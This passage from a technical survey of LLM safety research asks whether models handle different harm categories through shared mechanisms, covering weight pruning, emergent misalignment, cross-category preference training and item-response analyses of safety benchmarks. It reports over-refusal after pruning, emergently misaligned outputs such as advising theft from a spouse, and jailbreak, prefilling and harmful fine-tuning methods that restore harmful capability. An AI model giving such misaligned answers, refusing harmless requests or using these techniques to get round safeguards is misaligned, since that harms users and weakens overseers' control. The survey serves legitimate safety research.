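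This evidence is correlational, because each stage of OLMo-3's training changed more than the model's safety. Orgad said it was very hard to separate the effect of alignment from that of further training, and the revised paper calls for a more controlled study. The limit on lost accuracy is also loose for OLMo-3. Its versions scored only 33% to 45% on TriviaQA before pruning, so a loss of ten points is between a fifth and a third of their original score.

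Removing harmful answers without damaging ordinary abilities doesn't show that different kinds of harm share weights. A model could have five compact sets of weights, one for each category, each easy to remove without such damage. The researchers write that harmful capabilities become "more shared" in larger models, but their evidence is that harmful answers were easier to separate from general knowledge in Qwen models with 14 or 32 billion parameters than in those with 1.5 or 7 billion. The transfer tests covered only the three main models, all fully trained, so they don't show whether the categories were less connected before safety training.

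Repeating the transfer test on each version of OLMo-3 would answer that question. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* makes a similar comparison for activations, tracking the directions for subcategories such as violence, privacy and financial crime through training. But activations can distinguish kinds of harm even if the model does not have a separate way of writing each kind of harmful text.

### Producing harm and understanding it

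Measurements from two of the models show how much recognition and explanation survived pruning. The researchers supplied the opening of the answer for every measure in this table except the last:

| Measure | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen 14B before | Qwen 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score of answers (0–1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests recognised | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
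| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of explanations (1–5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Refusals when asked only to explain the harm | 50% | 100% | 1% | 99% |

Pruning damaged the models' ability to recognise harm much less than their ability to produce it, but Orgad and colleagues overstate the result when they describe detection as nearly fully retained. The pruned Llama model recognised every harmful request partly because it had become more likely to call any request harmful, and it wrongly flagged almost a third of harmless ones. Both models also refused nearly every request to explain a harm unless the researchers began the answer for them. The pruned weights evidently affect when a model refuses as well as what it can write.

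The reverse intervention, removing weights that support refusal, gave clearer evidence that refusing and producing harmful content are different. The models still wrote harmful answers fluently, but their explanations of why requests were harmful got worse. For example, one of Qwen's outputs gave the ambiguity of the phrase "pirate software" as the reason a request to pirate software was harmful. The weights found for producing, refusing, explaining and recognising harm barely overlapped, with Jaccard indices below 0.033.

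But a small overlap doesn't make these abilities independent. Removing the weights for explanation from the Qwen model raised its harm score from 0.17 to 0.51 under prefilling, perhaps because some of those weights also contribute to refusal.

### Harmless questions about money

General tests can miss damage to a model's performance on subjects close to a prohibited category, so the researchers wrote harmless finance questions modelled on the financial advice prompts in HEx-PHI. Pruning raised Llama's refusal rate on these questions from 2% to 70% and cut the share it answered at length from 86% to 12%. The Qwen models still answered about 90% at length, but the smaller one now apologised in 73% of cases and the larger one in 46%.

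Orgad and colleagues attribute this to the many financial requests that models learn to refuse, such as requests for insider-trading strategies. If they are right, the pruned weights correspond more closely to what safety training teaches models to refuse than to what is harmful. The effects of pruning might then spread to different subjects in a model trained on a different list of prohibited uses.

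### Relearning, and a change of title

The pruned weights are necessary for much of the model's harmful output, but they aren't the whole mechanism. When the researchers left the highest-ranked weights in place and removed the next group, harm scores still fell, though by less. Removing the highest-ranked weights also had little effect on emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow harm makes a model misbehave more widely.

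Fine-tuning the pruned models on a small set of harmful examples also brought back much of their ability to produce harmful answers, and Orgad said that adding prefilling restored it almost entirely. This shows that pruning had not erased the models' knowledge of harmful subjects. The result leaves open whether they relearned through the same weights, because fine-tuning could change weights that the researchers had set to zero.

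The recovery was less complete than the harm scores suggested. A second model rated each answer's usefulness to a malicious user from 1 to 10. Fine-tuned models that had never been pruned had a median rating of 9, while those that had been pruned gave more answers rated 1 to 4. Some of these low-rated answers were formatted as guides but lacked the substance. When asked for a tool to generate fake reviews, one pruned model gave only a name and a one-sentence description.

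The paper's title has become more cautious. The version listed for ICLR 2026 was titled *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Unified Mechanism*. The ICML 2026 title described the mechanism as "distinct, unified", and the latest title describes it as distinct and "shared across harm types". "Shared" fits the evidence better than "unified", since two kinds of harmful answer can depend on many of the same weights without sharing all of them.

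### A search that found no separate part

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, seem to contradict the pruning results. They found no cleanly separable linear subspace for safety. A linear subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions in a model's weights or activations. They tested whether such a subspace encodes safety, whether removing one removes harmful behaviour, and whether safety separates from general learning at any layer. They also checked whether changes in general ability or excessive refusal could explain their results.

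Both findings can be true because removing a subspace is different from removing selected weights. Suppose one weight, a, supports both harmful and ordinary answers, and another, b, supports only harmful ones. If fine-tuning a model to be harmful changes a by 10 and b by 1, the direction of change is (10, 1), which consists almost entirely of a. Removing that direction therefore damages ordinary answers as well as harmful ones, while pruning b alone damages only harmful ones.

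Orgad and colleagues designed their method to find weights like b by protecting every weight that matters much for ordinary tasks. Their success shows that such weights exist and that several kinds of harmful answer rely on them. It doesn't show that everything a model uses to write malware or hate speech is separate from its general abilities, and Ponkshe and colleagues give reason to doubt that it is.

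The two groups also studied different behaviour. Ponkshe and colleagues studied safety, which includes recognising and refusing harmful requests, while Orgad and colleagues' pruning results are strongest for writing harmful answers. When Orgad and colleagues tried to remove recognition instead, one of their models, Llama, behaved much as Ponkshe and colleagues would expect. As they pruned more of the weights Llama used to detect harm, its general knowledge and the coherence of its answers also declined, and they found no setting that removed detection alone.

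## Training on one kind of harm and testing on others

Pruning the weights for malware also made the model less able to produce hate speech, but removing weights can break a step that every harmful answer needs. Researchers can instead train a model on one kind of harm and test it on others. If the model keeps fraud and hate separate, training it on examples of fraud should not change how it handles hate. Experimenters can check this from the model's behaviour, without guessing which layer or direction matters.

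### Narrow training with wide effects

Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in 2025, and again in *Nature* in 2026, that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of faulty output can make it misbehave in unrelated areas. They called this emergent misalignment. One of their training sets paired ordinary coding tasks with insecure code.

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such coding examples or on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions. They then gave the models 320 prompts meant to provoke insults, stereotypes or harmful advice. A judge model scored ten answers to each prompt from 0 (harmless) to 1 (overtly harmful), and the researchers kept only the worst score. Finally, they retrained the fine-tuned models on correct answers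 to the same trivia questions or on secure code.

| Training data | Before | After faulty data | After correct data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Trivia | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 |

Wrong trivia answers share little subject matter with insults or crime, so overlapping prompts probably don't explain the increase. A model with a completely separate mechanism for each harm should not have changed this way.

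The scores overstate how often the models gave harmful answers, because each one reflects the worst of ten attempts. Suppose that every answer is either harmless or overtly harmful, and that each has the same probability p of being harmful. The average score is then

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰,

which is 0.39 for p = 0.05 and 0.71 for p = 0.12. The models might therefore have given harmful answers only 5% or 12% of the time. The increase over the original models is still large, since their score of 0.07 corresponds to less than 1%.

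Retraining on correct trivia answers also made the models less abusive. Retraining on the same questions could simply have reversed the earlier changes to the weights, so the models may not have learned anything general about safety. The recovery also varied with model size. The largest trivia model's score fell from 0.80 to 0.18, whereas the smallest code model's score rose from 0.21 to 0.23. These figures are averages over many topics, so they don't show whether the damage spread evenly or fell mainly on a few kinds of harm.

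One explanation is that narrow training strengthens a general "persona", a pattern in the activations that leads the model to answer as a malicious or careless character would. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) provides some evidence for a common pattern. Probes for harmful behaviour, trained on one misaligned model, beat chance on the others in all 30 pairings. But probes often keep working after fine-tuning. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes trained on base models performed about as well on two successors of each model, even though the safety direction had turned by up to 35 degrees. So a probe could work on several misaligned models because they inherited the same way of representing harmful text, whatever caused their misbehaviour.

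### Pruning the weights behind the spread

Orgad and colleagues tested for a common cause by pruning weights. They used three sets of bad advice, on medicine, extreme sports and finance, and the same three models as in their main experiments. For each subject, they fine-tuned a model on the bad advice and found the weights that contributed most to its answers. They then pruned those weights from the original model and fine-tuned it on bad advice.

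The researchers measured emergent misalignment by asking the models open-ended questions and counting answers that were misaligned, coherent and unrelated to the training subject. For example, a model trained on risky financial advice suggested street racing to a user who complained of boredom. A model trained on bad medical advice told a user who was fed up with her husband to consider stealing from him. After pruning, the same model suggested couples therapy.

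Pruning reduced such answers in every model and subject when the pruned weights had been found with the same subject as the later training. Pruning weights found with one subject also reduced the spread from training on another in most cases. Pruning random weights did not reduce it. The three sets of weights overlapped more with each other than with the weights for trivia questions.

A pruned model might behave better only because it can no longer learn from the bad advice. To check this, Orgad and colleagues tested each model on the same questions they had used to choose the weights. Before fine-tuning, the models scored at most 0.54 out of 10 for giving bad advice of that kind. After fine-tuning, their scores were high, and nearly the same with or without pruning. The pruned models had learned to give bad medical advice but were less likely than unpruned models to give bad answers to questions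 about marriage or boredom. Pruning had some side effects. One Qwen model became much worse at coding after losing the weights chosen with questions about extreme sports.

By contrast, when the researchers removed the weights responsible for answering harmful requests and then trained the models on bad advice, emergent misalignment fell only in some cases, and by much less. Orgad and colleagues conclude that complying with harmful requests and giving harmful answers to innocent questions are distinct problems. Models may therefore have at least two mechanisms for harm, each shared across several subjects.

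Another explanation is possible because the models were pruned before they were fine-tuned. Fine-tuning on harmful examples had already restored much of the pruned models' ability to answer harmful requests, so fine-tuning on bad advice might also rebuild what pruning removed. Pruning the weights found with bad advice may have a more lasting effect because this kind of training would otherwise change those weights. In that case, the two sets of weights reflect different ways a model learns to misbehave, and the resulting behaviours could still have much in common. A useful test would be to prune the weights for emergent misalignment and then check whether the model still complies with harmful requests under a jailbreak.

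The three subjects are also more alike than fraud and hate are. All three training sets consist of advice that puts the user at risk, so the common part could be a disregard for the user's safety. Repeating the experiment with insecure code or wrong trivia would test whether the same weights matter when the training data contain no dangerous advice.

### Safety training in one category at a time

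Safety training on one kind of harm can also protect against others. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) used direct preference optimisation to train models to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones. They trained separate versions of each model on general safety data and on each of three domains: cybercrime, physical harm and toxicity (which includes insults and discrimination). They then tested every version on all three domains.

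The original models gave usable help with at most 6% of harmful requests when asked directly, so Guan and colleagues used a jailbreak to make differences visible. The table shows how often two of the three models gave usable help with the jailbreak, averaged over three training runs.

| Model and test requests | Before training | General data | Cybercrime data | Physical-harm data | Toxicity data |
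|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, cybercrime | 61% | 25% | 42% | 25% | 36% |
| Llama 8B, physical harm | 40% | 15% | 22% | 16% | 16% |
| Llama 8B, toxicity | 13% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| Qwen 14B, cybercrime | 37% | 26% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Qwen 14B, physical harm | 36% | 28% | 33% | 25% | 28% |
| Qwen 14B, toxicity | 16% | 8% | 14% | 8% | 9% |

Training Llama on toxicity alone protected it against physical-harm requests about as well as training it on physical harm did. It answered 16.0% of those requests after toxicity training and 15.6% after physical-harm training. The gap was slightly larger in Qwen, at 27.6% and 25.3%. On toxicity requests, the two kinds of training gave results within about a percentage point of each other in both models, and physical-harm training did slightly better in Qwen. These results are hard to explain if the models use separate mechanisms for the two kinds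 of harm.

Training on cybercrime protected Llama against cybercrime requests less than training on either of the other domains did, and it didn't protect Qwen at all. Part of the reason may be that the cybercrime set had only 787 pairs of answers, while the others had 1,500. In a separate test on the smallest model, increasing the number of general training pairs from 1,000 to 2,000 reduced harmful answers from 24% to 13%. Another possible reason is that the training examples had to involve both cybercrime and privacy violation, while the test requests came from a benchmark category about breaking into computer systems.

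Guan and colleagues also tried steering the models in a fixed direction, but this barely changed the models' behaviour. A more flexible steering method, which learns to move activations from unsafe answers towards safe ones, worked better, though not as well as preference training.

For the two models in the table, preference training and the flexible form of steering give 12 comparisons between a category-specific version and a general one. The specific version did better in four: toxicity and physical harm with preference training, and cybercrime and physical harm with steering. It led by no more than about two requests in 75. The general version did better in the other eight, by up to 17 percentage points. Repeated runs typically varied by about two points for preference training and more than four for steering, so none of the specific version's leads is convincing.

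A model that learned to refuse everything would show the same transfer. Llama and Qwen did not learn to do this in Guan and colleagues' main experiment, which used 5,406 general training pairs. Llama refused 11% of harmless prompts before preference training and 9% afterwards, while Qwen went from 3% to 5%. But the smallest model went from refusing 48% of harmless prompts to refusing 69%.

General data also has a larger effect when the training is harmful. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a study of models that write code, found that general harmful examples weakened safety on coding requests more than harmful coding examples did. After harmful fine-tuning, three models complied with 97% to 98% of the harmful requests in a test set, but probes on their later layers still separated harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUROC above 0.97. The fine-tuning seems to have changed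 how the models responded while leaving their information about harm largely intact. If the models respond to coding and other harmful requests in a common way, that would explain why examples from outside coding were enough to weaken safety on coding requests.

### Systems with a part for each harm

Some developers nevertheless build safeguards with separate parts for separate harms. In *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026) added six adapters to a language model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers can switch on when needed. Five correct profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behaviour and violence, and the sixth handles harm in general. A seventh adapter, the router, takes the model's draft answer and selects which of the six should rewrite it.

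The router's F1 score, which combines how many cases it catches with how often it is right, was above 80% across the six types. This shows that the types can be told apart in text, though possibly by topic alone. The labels used to score the router came from another AI model, so the score measures agreement with that model's way of dividing harm. To show that the harms need separate treatment, the six adapters would have to outperform a single adapter of the same total size trained on all the data.

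Campbell and colleagues argue for modules mainly on practical grounds. What counts as harmful depends on culture and regulation, and an organisation can add or remove one adapter with only minor retraining of the router. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) likewise predicts that extending its probe to biological weapons will require new training data, policies and evaluations. The probe enforces a fixed policy on cyber misuse, and even a model with one general harm signal would not contain the exact boundary of such a policy.

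### Leaving a category out of a detector

The test is cleaner with guard classifiers, which screen prompts before a model answers them. Researchers can remove one harm category from the classifier's training data and then measure how well it detects that category. There is little evidence of this kind, and much of it isn't about the harm categories in usage policies.

In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) left four risk topics out of a classifier's training. On three of them, it did nearly as well as a classifier trained on all topics, but on copyright its accuracy was only 62.2%. Unlike most other harmful requests, a request to reproduce a song's lyrics need not contain hostile or dangerous language. Whether it breaks a rule depends on who owns the song and what the law permits, which a classifier can't infer from examples of violence or drug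 dealing.

This suggests that a general sense of harm covers the categories people would readily call harmful but misses those that depend on a legal rule. Four topics are too few to establish the pattern. The classifier is also a small separate model, with at most 304 million parameters, so its errors are better evidence of what the categories have in common as text than of how a chatbot represents them.

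*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found a much larger drop with probes on a model's activations. Accuracy on harmful requests was 71.1% when Fomin left one dataset at a time out of training, but 44.6% when he left out every dataset of harmful requests. The probes then learned only from the remaining kinds of attack, including jailbreaks and prompt injections, where an attacker hides instructions in material such as an email. The drop of 26.5 percentage points therefore shows that learning to detect those attacks doesn't prepare a probe to detect plain harmful requests. It isn't evidence that fraud and hate are separate, because Fomin left both out of training at the same time.

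*ProGuard* (2025) tested whether models notice when a taxonomy has no category for a harm. It removed half the categories from several harm taxonomies at random and asked models whether unsafe content fitted any that remained. When none fitted, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini tended to choose one anyway. A model can fail this test even if it recognises the content as harmful. A developer who used such a model to sort incidents could count a new kind of harm under an existing category.

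*Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) left a toxicity dataset out of training and then put a few toxic examples in the prompt. The model adapted quickly, which the study attributes to "shared harmfulness cues". However, because the prompt included toxic examples, this did not test the model on an unseen category. In one version, the model had also already been trained on spam and negative sentiment, and negative sentiment shares much of its hostile wording with toxicity.

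### When overlap looks like transfer

Overlap between categories, which can make their directions look alike, can also inflate transfer scores. Suppose that a classifier trained on fraud detects 95% of fraud prompts and flags 5% of everything else. If a fraction m of the economic-harm prompts are also about fraud, the classifier will flag

0.95m + 0.05(1 − m)

of them. In CatQA, three of the five subcategories of economic harm are kinds of fraud, so m could be 0.6. The classifier would then flag 59% of economic-harm prompts, although it had learned nothing about economic harm beyond fraud. Scored only on the other two subcategories, it would flag 5%.

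Orgad and colleagues excluded such prompts from their test on harmful requests. Guan and colleagues sorted their test prompts so that none appeared in two domains, and the prompts in any two of their training sets overlapped by at most 0.2%. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) keeps each prompt and its rewrites together in either the training data or the test data, a related precaution against near-copies.

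Removing duplicates doesn't remove shared vocabulary. On one independent prompt set, the probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful. To test for this problem, *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* used another model to rewrite everyday instructions with one or two violent or criminal-sounding words, leaving the request unchanged. The models it studied typically refused only 4% of these. A transfer experiment could include such prompts for the category left out of training. If a detector flagged them as often as harmful prompts from that category, vocabulary would explain its apparent success.

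The source of the data can bias the result in either direction. Fomin used a model's activations to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from, with up to 96.6% accuracy. Eleven of those datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so recognising the dataset was often enough to tell whether a prompt was malicious. When the training and test categories come from the same harmful dataset, their shared style can be mistaken for transfer between harms, while a change in style between datasets can be mistaken for separation between harms. Probes that Wang and colleagues tested on unfamiliar datasets lost between 15 and 99 percentage points of accuracy, enough to hide a common harm signal.

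Experimenters can separate the effect of a new category from the effect of a new dataset by varying the two independently. For example, they could train a probe on fraud from one source, then test it on fraud from a second source and on hate from both sources. A drop in accuracy on fraud from the second source would come from the change of dataset, and any further drop on hate from that source would come from the change of category. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses part of this design for models that take images as well as text. It trains on direct harm alone and tests on a separate bias dataset, and also does the reverse.

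Safety training needs its own control, because any preference training might make a model less responsive to jailbreaks. Guan and colleagues could train another version on pairs of answers that differ in something unrelated to harm, such as clarity. If that version resisted cybercrime requests just as well as the version trained on toxicity, the protection would come from the training method. If it didn't, the toxicity examples must have taught the model something that also applies to cybercrime.

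## Whether safety scores in different categories rise and fall together across models

In the pruning and training experiments, researchers changed one model at a time. They can also compare many models' scores to see whether those that do well on fraud also do well on hate. This needs no access to weights or activations, so it works for closed models such as Claude and GPT. The analysis starts with a table that a textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab calls a response matrix. It has one row for each model and one column for each test prompt, and each entry records how that model did on that prompt.

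### How many factors the scores need

Factor analysis is a way to explain the correlations among many scores with a few factors. In the simplest case, each score is a multiple of one factor plus a part unique to that score. If fraud scores correlate with the factor at 0.9 and hate scores at 0.6, fraud and hate scores should correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. One factor is enough if products like this reproduce all the correlations between categories.

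Real scores seldom fit perfectly, so researchers look at the eigenvalues of the correlation table, which measure how much the models vary along each of several independent axes. Suppose that fraud and malware scores have a correlation of 0.8, as do hate and harassment scores, and that every correlation between the two pairs is 0.5. The eigenvalues are 2.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The first axis represents overall safety and accounts for 2.8 / 4 = 70% of the variation. The second separates models that handle fraud and malware better from models that handle hate and harassment better. Zhang and colleagues treat scores as one-dimensional if the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second is above 3. The ratio here is 3.5, so the example would pass even though it contains two distinct pairs.

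Item response theory applies the same idea to individual prompts, where each answer is either safe or unsafe. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, describe its models as factor models for answers that fall into categories. The two-parameter version gives the probability of a safe answer as

P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. For a careful model with θ = 1 and a careless one with θ = −1, three invented prompts would work like this:

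| Prompt | a | b | Careful model answers safely | Careless model answers safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 2 | 0 | 88% | 12% |
| Blunt | 0.5 | 0 | 62% | 38% |
| Very easy | 2 | −4 | 100% | 100% |

The very easy prompt doesn't help compare these two models. Giving each model a single ability score, θ, assumes there is only one factor, so researchers who suspect several factors give each model several ability scores and check whether predictions improve.

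### One dominant factor across 18 kinds of harm

Zhang and colleagues tested 61 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek on MultiJail, a set of 315 requests in ten languages with labels for 18 kinds of harm, including fraud, weapons, hate speech and self-harm. They collected ten answers to each request in each language, and GPT-5.2 judged whether each of the 1.9 million answers was safe. The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times as large as the second, so models that refused one kind of harm generally refused the others.

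On XSafety, a second dataset with 14 categories, the ratio was 3.31, which the researchers call borderline. They collected one answer per prompt for this dataset, and random variation between answers can hide a common factor. When they simulated scores that depended on a single factor, the first axis accounted for 73% of the variation with ten answers per prompt but only 24% with one. XSafety also includes prompts that try to divert a model from its instructions, so its categories differ in more than topic.

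Zhang and colleagues also checked whether prompts in the same category had anything in common beyond overall safety. They removed the results that overall safety alone would predict, then correlated what was left between pairs of prompts. The average correlation was 0.027 for prompts in the same category and 0.004 for prompts in different categories, both far below the conventional warning level of 0.2.

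Small correlations between prompts can add up in a category score, which averages many of them. MultiJail has about 17 prompts per category. If each pair has a leftover correlation of 0.027, the part they share makes up

16 × 0.027 / (1 + 16 × 0.027) = 0.30

of the leftover variation in the category's average. A category score may therefore carry some information that overall safety lacks, even if the general factor is much larger.

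The models agreed only moderately on which categories were hardest. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.465. For 61 rankings, this means that two of them had an average correlation of

(61 × 0.465 − 1) / 60 = 0.46.

Almost every configuration was safest on requests for personal information, but fraud's rank among the categories varied widely between configurations. A model can therefore be safer than another overall but weaker on fraud. The differences may be slight, because the average share of safe answers was between 86.5% and 94.6% in every category except personal information.

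Zhang and colleagues ran 16 models at up to four levels of randomness each, so many of the 61 configurations are near-copies. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) warns that a group of closely related rankings can inflate Kendall's W, although removing such a group from its own data did not lower the figure. The effect on Zhang and colleagues' result must be small, because only 88 of the 1,830 pairs of configurations come from the same model. Even if all 88 agreed perfectly, the average correlation for the other pairs would still be 0.43.

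The near-copies matter more for the factor analysis, because 16 models from five developers provide few independent cases. The researchers repeated their item response analysis with one configuration per model and got almost the same ability rankings, but they did not report an eigenvalue ratio for that smaller set.

A category's results can also depend heavily on one prompt. Zhang and colleagues looked for prompts that were harder in a particular language than their difficulty in English and the language's general difficulty would predict. Among the 100 most extreme cases, theft had the largest average gap. But seven of the 15 largest gaps came from translations of a single question about hot-wiring a car, and the Bengali version had become a question about warming a car.

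### Eight benchmarks and three factors

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera and colleagues collected answers from up to 192 models to more than 5,000 prompts from eight benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability separately on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variation in abilities and fitted the data badly. Two factors explained 69%, and three explained 77%. Random variation is unlikely to explain the low figure for one factor, because each ability estimate is based on at least 200 prompts.

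| Factor | Benchmarks | What counts as success | How the researchers scored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SorryBench, AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model as judge |
| Refusal strictness, reversed | OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model as judge |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Giving true answers | Similarity to reference answers |
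| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Trained classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Matching fixed phrases |
| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | Handling risky health questions well | Matching fixed phrases |

These factors do not match the categories in usage policies. HarmBench, Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench all consist of harmful requests on many subjects, but each belongs to a different factor.

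Refusal strictness is the clearest of the three factors. Models' abilities on HarmBench and SorryBench correlated at 0.89 with each other and at about −0.7 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so the factor seems to measure how readily a model refuses, not just how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

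The same could be true of the dominant factor in MultiJail. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score in all 18 categories. In a check by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 requests as harmless or mostly harmless, including one that asked how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. Without a matching set of harmless requests, the scores cannot distinguish a general ability to spot harm from a general tendency to refuse.

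The other two factors are harder to interpret. Do-Not-Answer tests refusal, although its factor is called truthfulness, and AdvBench mostly contains blunt requests with little context, although its factor is called contextual harm. The factors may partly reflect how the researchers scored answers. All four benchmarks in the refusal group used a language model as judge, while both benchmarks in the contextual-harm group used phrase matching, which can miss a refusal in unusual words. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that, in five other benchmarks, scoring methods introduced more variation than the prompts did. Rescoring all eight benchmarks with one judge would test this explanation by showing whether the same three groups remain.

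The number of factors is also uncertain. Rivera and colleagues consider only the finding of at least two factors robust, because some of their criteria favour two over three. That finding rules out treating the eight benchmarks as measures of one safety ability. For instance, abilities on AHB and TruthfulQA correlated at −0.56, so models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other.

### Changing the topic and changing the test

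Zhang and colleagues varied the topic but kept the kind of test the same. All their prompts were meant to be harmful, a refusal always counted as safe, and one model judged every answer. Rivera and colleagues varied the kind of test and averaged over topics. The two sets of results are compatible if models differ mainly in how readily they refuse, whatever the topic, and this readiness is only weakly related to how truthful they are.

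A study of HarmBench alone allows a more direct comparison, because HarmBench labels its prompts by both topic and kind of request. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) fitted item response models to 80% of the answers from 81 language models, then predicted the rest. One item response model gave each language model a separate ability for each of three kinds of request: direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Another used a separate ability for each of seven topics, such as cybercrime, misinformation and harassment.

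The researchers measured prediction error by log-loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what happened. The best single-ability model scored 0.322, the model with three kinds of request scored 0.258, and the model with seven topics scored 0.255. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 72%, 77% and 77% for the correct outcome. Dividing harm into seven topics therefore predicted outcomes better than not dividing it, but hardly better than dividing it into three kinds of request.

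Both divisions keep copyright separate, and it was the topic least correlated with the others. Abilities on the other six topics generally correlated at 0.65 to 0.85 with each other, but only at 0.34 to 0.64 with copyright. Stewart and colleagues point out that reproducing a protected text depends largely on whether the model memorised it. A model that hasn't memorised a song can't reproduce its lyrics, even if it doesn't refuse the request. But copyright doesn't explain the whole result, because when the researchers removed it, separate abilities for direct requests and longer scenarios still predicted answers slightly better than a single ability did (log-loss of 0.278 against 0.293).

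The correlations of 0.65 to 0.85 fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that most kinds of harm rise and fall together, but they are low enough for a model's rank to change from one topic to another. They measure agreement between topics within one benchmark, not between two benchmarks on the same topic.

Safety scores rise and fall together less when the tests differ more. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22, and the researchers declined to infer a general safety factor. The first axis still accounted for 49% of the variation, but the pattern changed when they left out Meta's models, so a large first axis can depend on which models are in the sample.

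### Ranking models with a few prompts

If many prompts give similar information about a model, evaluators don't need to use all of them. An adaptive test picks each prompt according to the model's previous answers. It starts with a guess at the model's ability and selects the prompt with the most information,

I = a² × P × (1 − P),

where P is the probability of a safe answer at the estimated ability. The test then updates the estimate and repeats the process. A prompt is most informative when the model is equally likely to pass or fail. At that point, the sharp prompt in the earlier table has an information value of 1 and the blunt one has 0.06.

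Spagliardi and colleagues tried this on six benchmarks. They held back ten models at a time and measured how closely the short test's ranking of them matched the full benchmark's, where 1 is a perfect match. The table gives the number of adaptive prompts needed to reach at least 0.90, except for SafetyBench, where the adaptive test never reached it. The table also compares each result with that from the same number of randomly chosen prompts.

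| Benchmark | All prompts | Prompts used | Match, adaptive | Match, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Rivera and colleagues got similar results. About ten adaptively selected prompts, 1% to 3% of each full benchmark, reproduced the model rankings on HarmBench, SorryBench and OR-Bench-Hard with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. Three fixed tests of 25 prompts each reproduced the rankings on their three factors with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. Selected prompts had less of an advantage over random ones as the tests got longer. With 50 prompts, random selection estimated scores at least as well as adaptive selection on five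 of the eight benchmarks.

The success of random prompts on AIR-Bench is strong evidence that its categories rise and fall together. In Spagliardi and colleagues' study, 38 random prompts matched the full ranking at 0.93, although they could cover at most 38 of the 314 narrowest categories. Suppose instead that scores in different categories were unrelated and equally variable, and that one prompt revealed everything about its category. The correlation between the average over 38 categories and the average over all 314 would then be only

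√(38 / 314) = 0.35.

But a short test can reproduce an overall ranking without reproducing the category scores. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a study of assistants that process images and sound as well as text, found that Muse Spark 1.2 gave relatively few unsafe answers overall but was disproportionately weak on psychological harm. A six-prompt test could easily miss that weakness by including no prompts about psychological harm. Spagliardi and colleagues themselves caution that safety may not be a single trait and suggest using several abilities in future work.

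Short tests also depend on differences between models, which are disappearing on some benchmarks. On the Anthropic Red Team prompts, 67 of 77 models answered safely more than 95% of the time. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 1.00, while Mistral Large scored 0.17. Such scores can show that Mistral Large is less safe, but not whether the two leading models would fail in the same categories on harder tests. A general factor in such data mostly reflects the difference between models with weak safeguards and models with strong ones.

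### Separate safeguards can produce a single factor

Zhang and colleagues treat their dominant factor as evidence that models do not learn a separate "safety circuit" for each topic, but differences between developers could produce the same factor.

Suppose that four models each have one safeguard against fraud and another against hate, with no weights or activations in common. A careful developer made models A and B, which adds 10 points to both safeguards. A careless one made C and D, which takes 10 points off both. Each safeguard is also 5 points stronger or weaker for reasons of its own, such as the quality of the training examples. With a starting score of 80, the models refuse these percentages of harmful requests:

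| Model | Developer | Fraud | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Careful | 80 + 10 + 5 = 95 | 80 + 10 + 5 = 95 |
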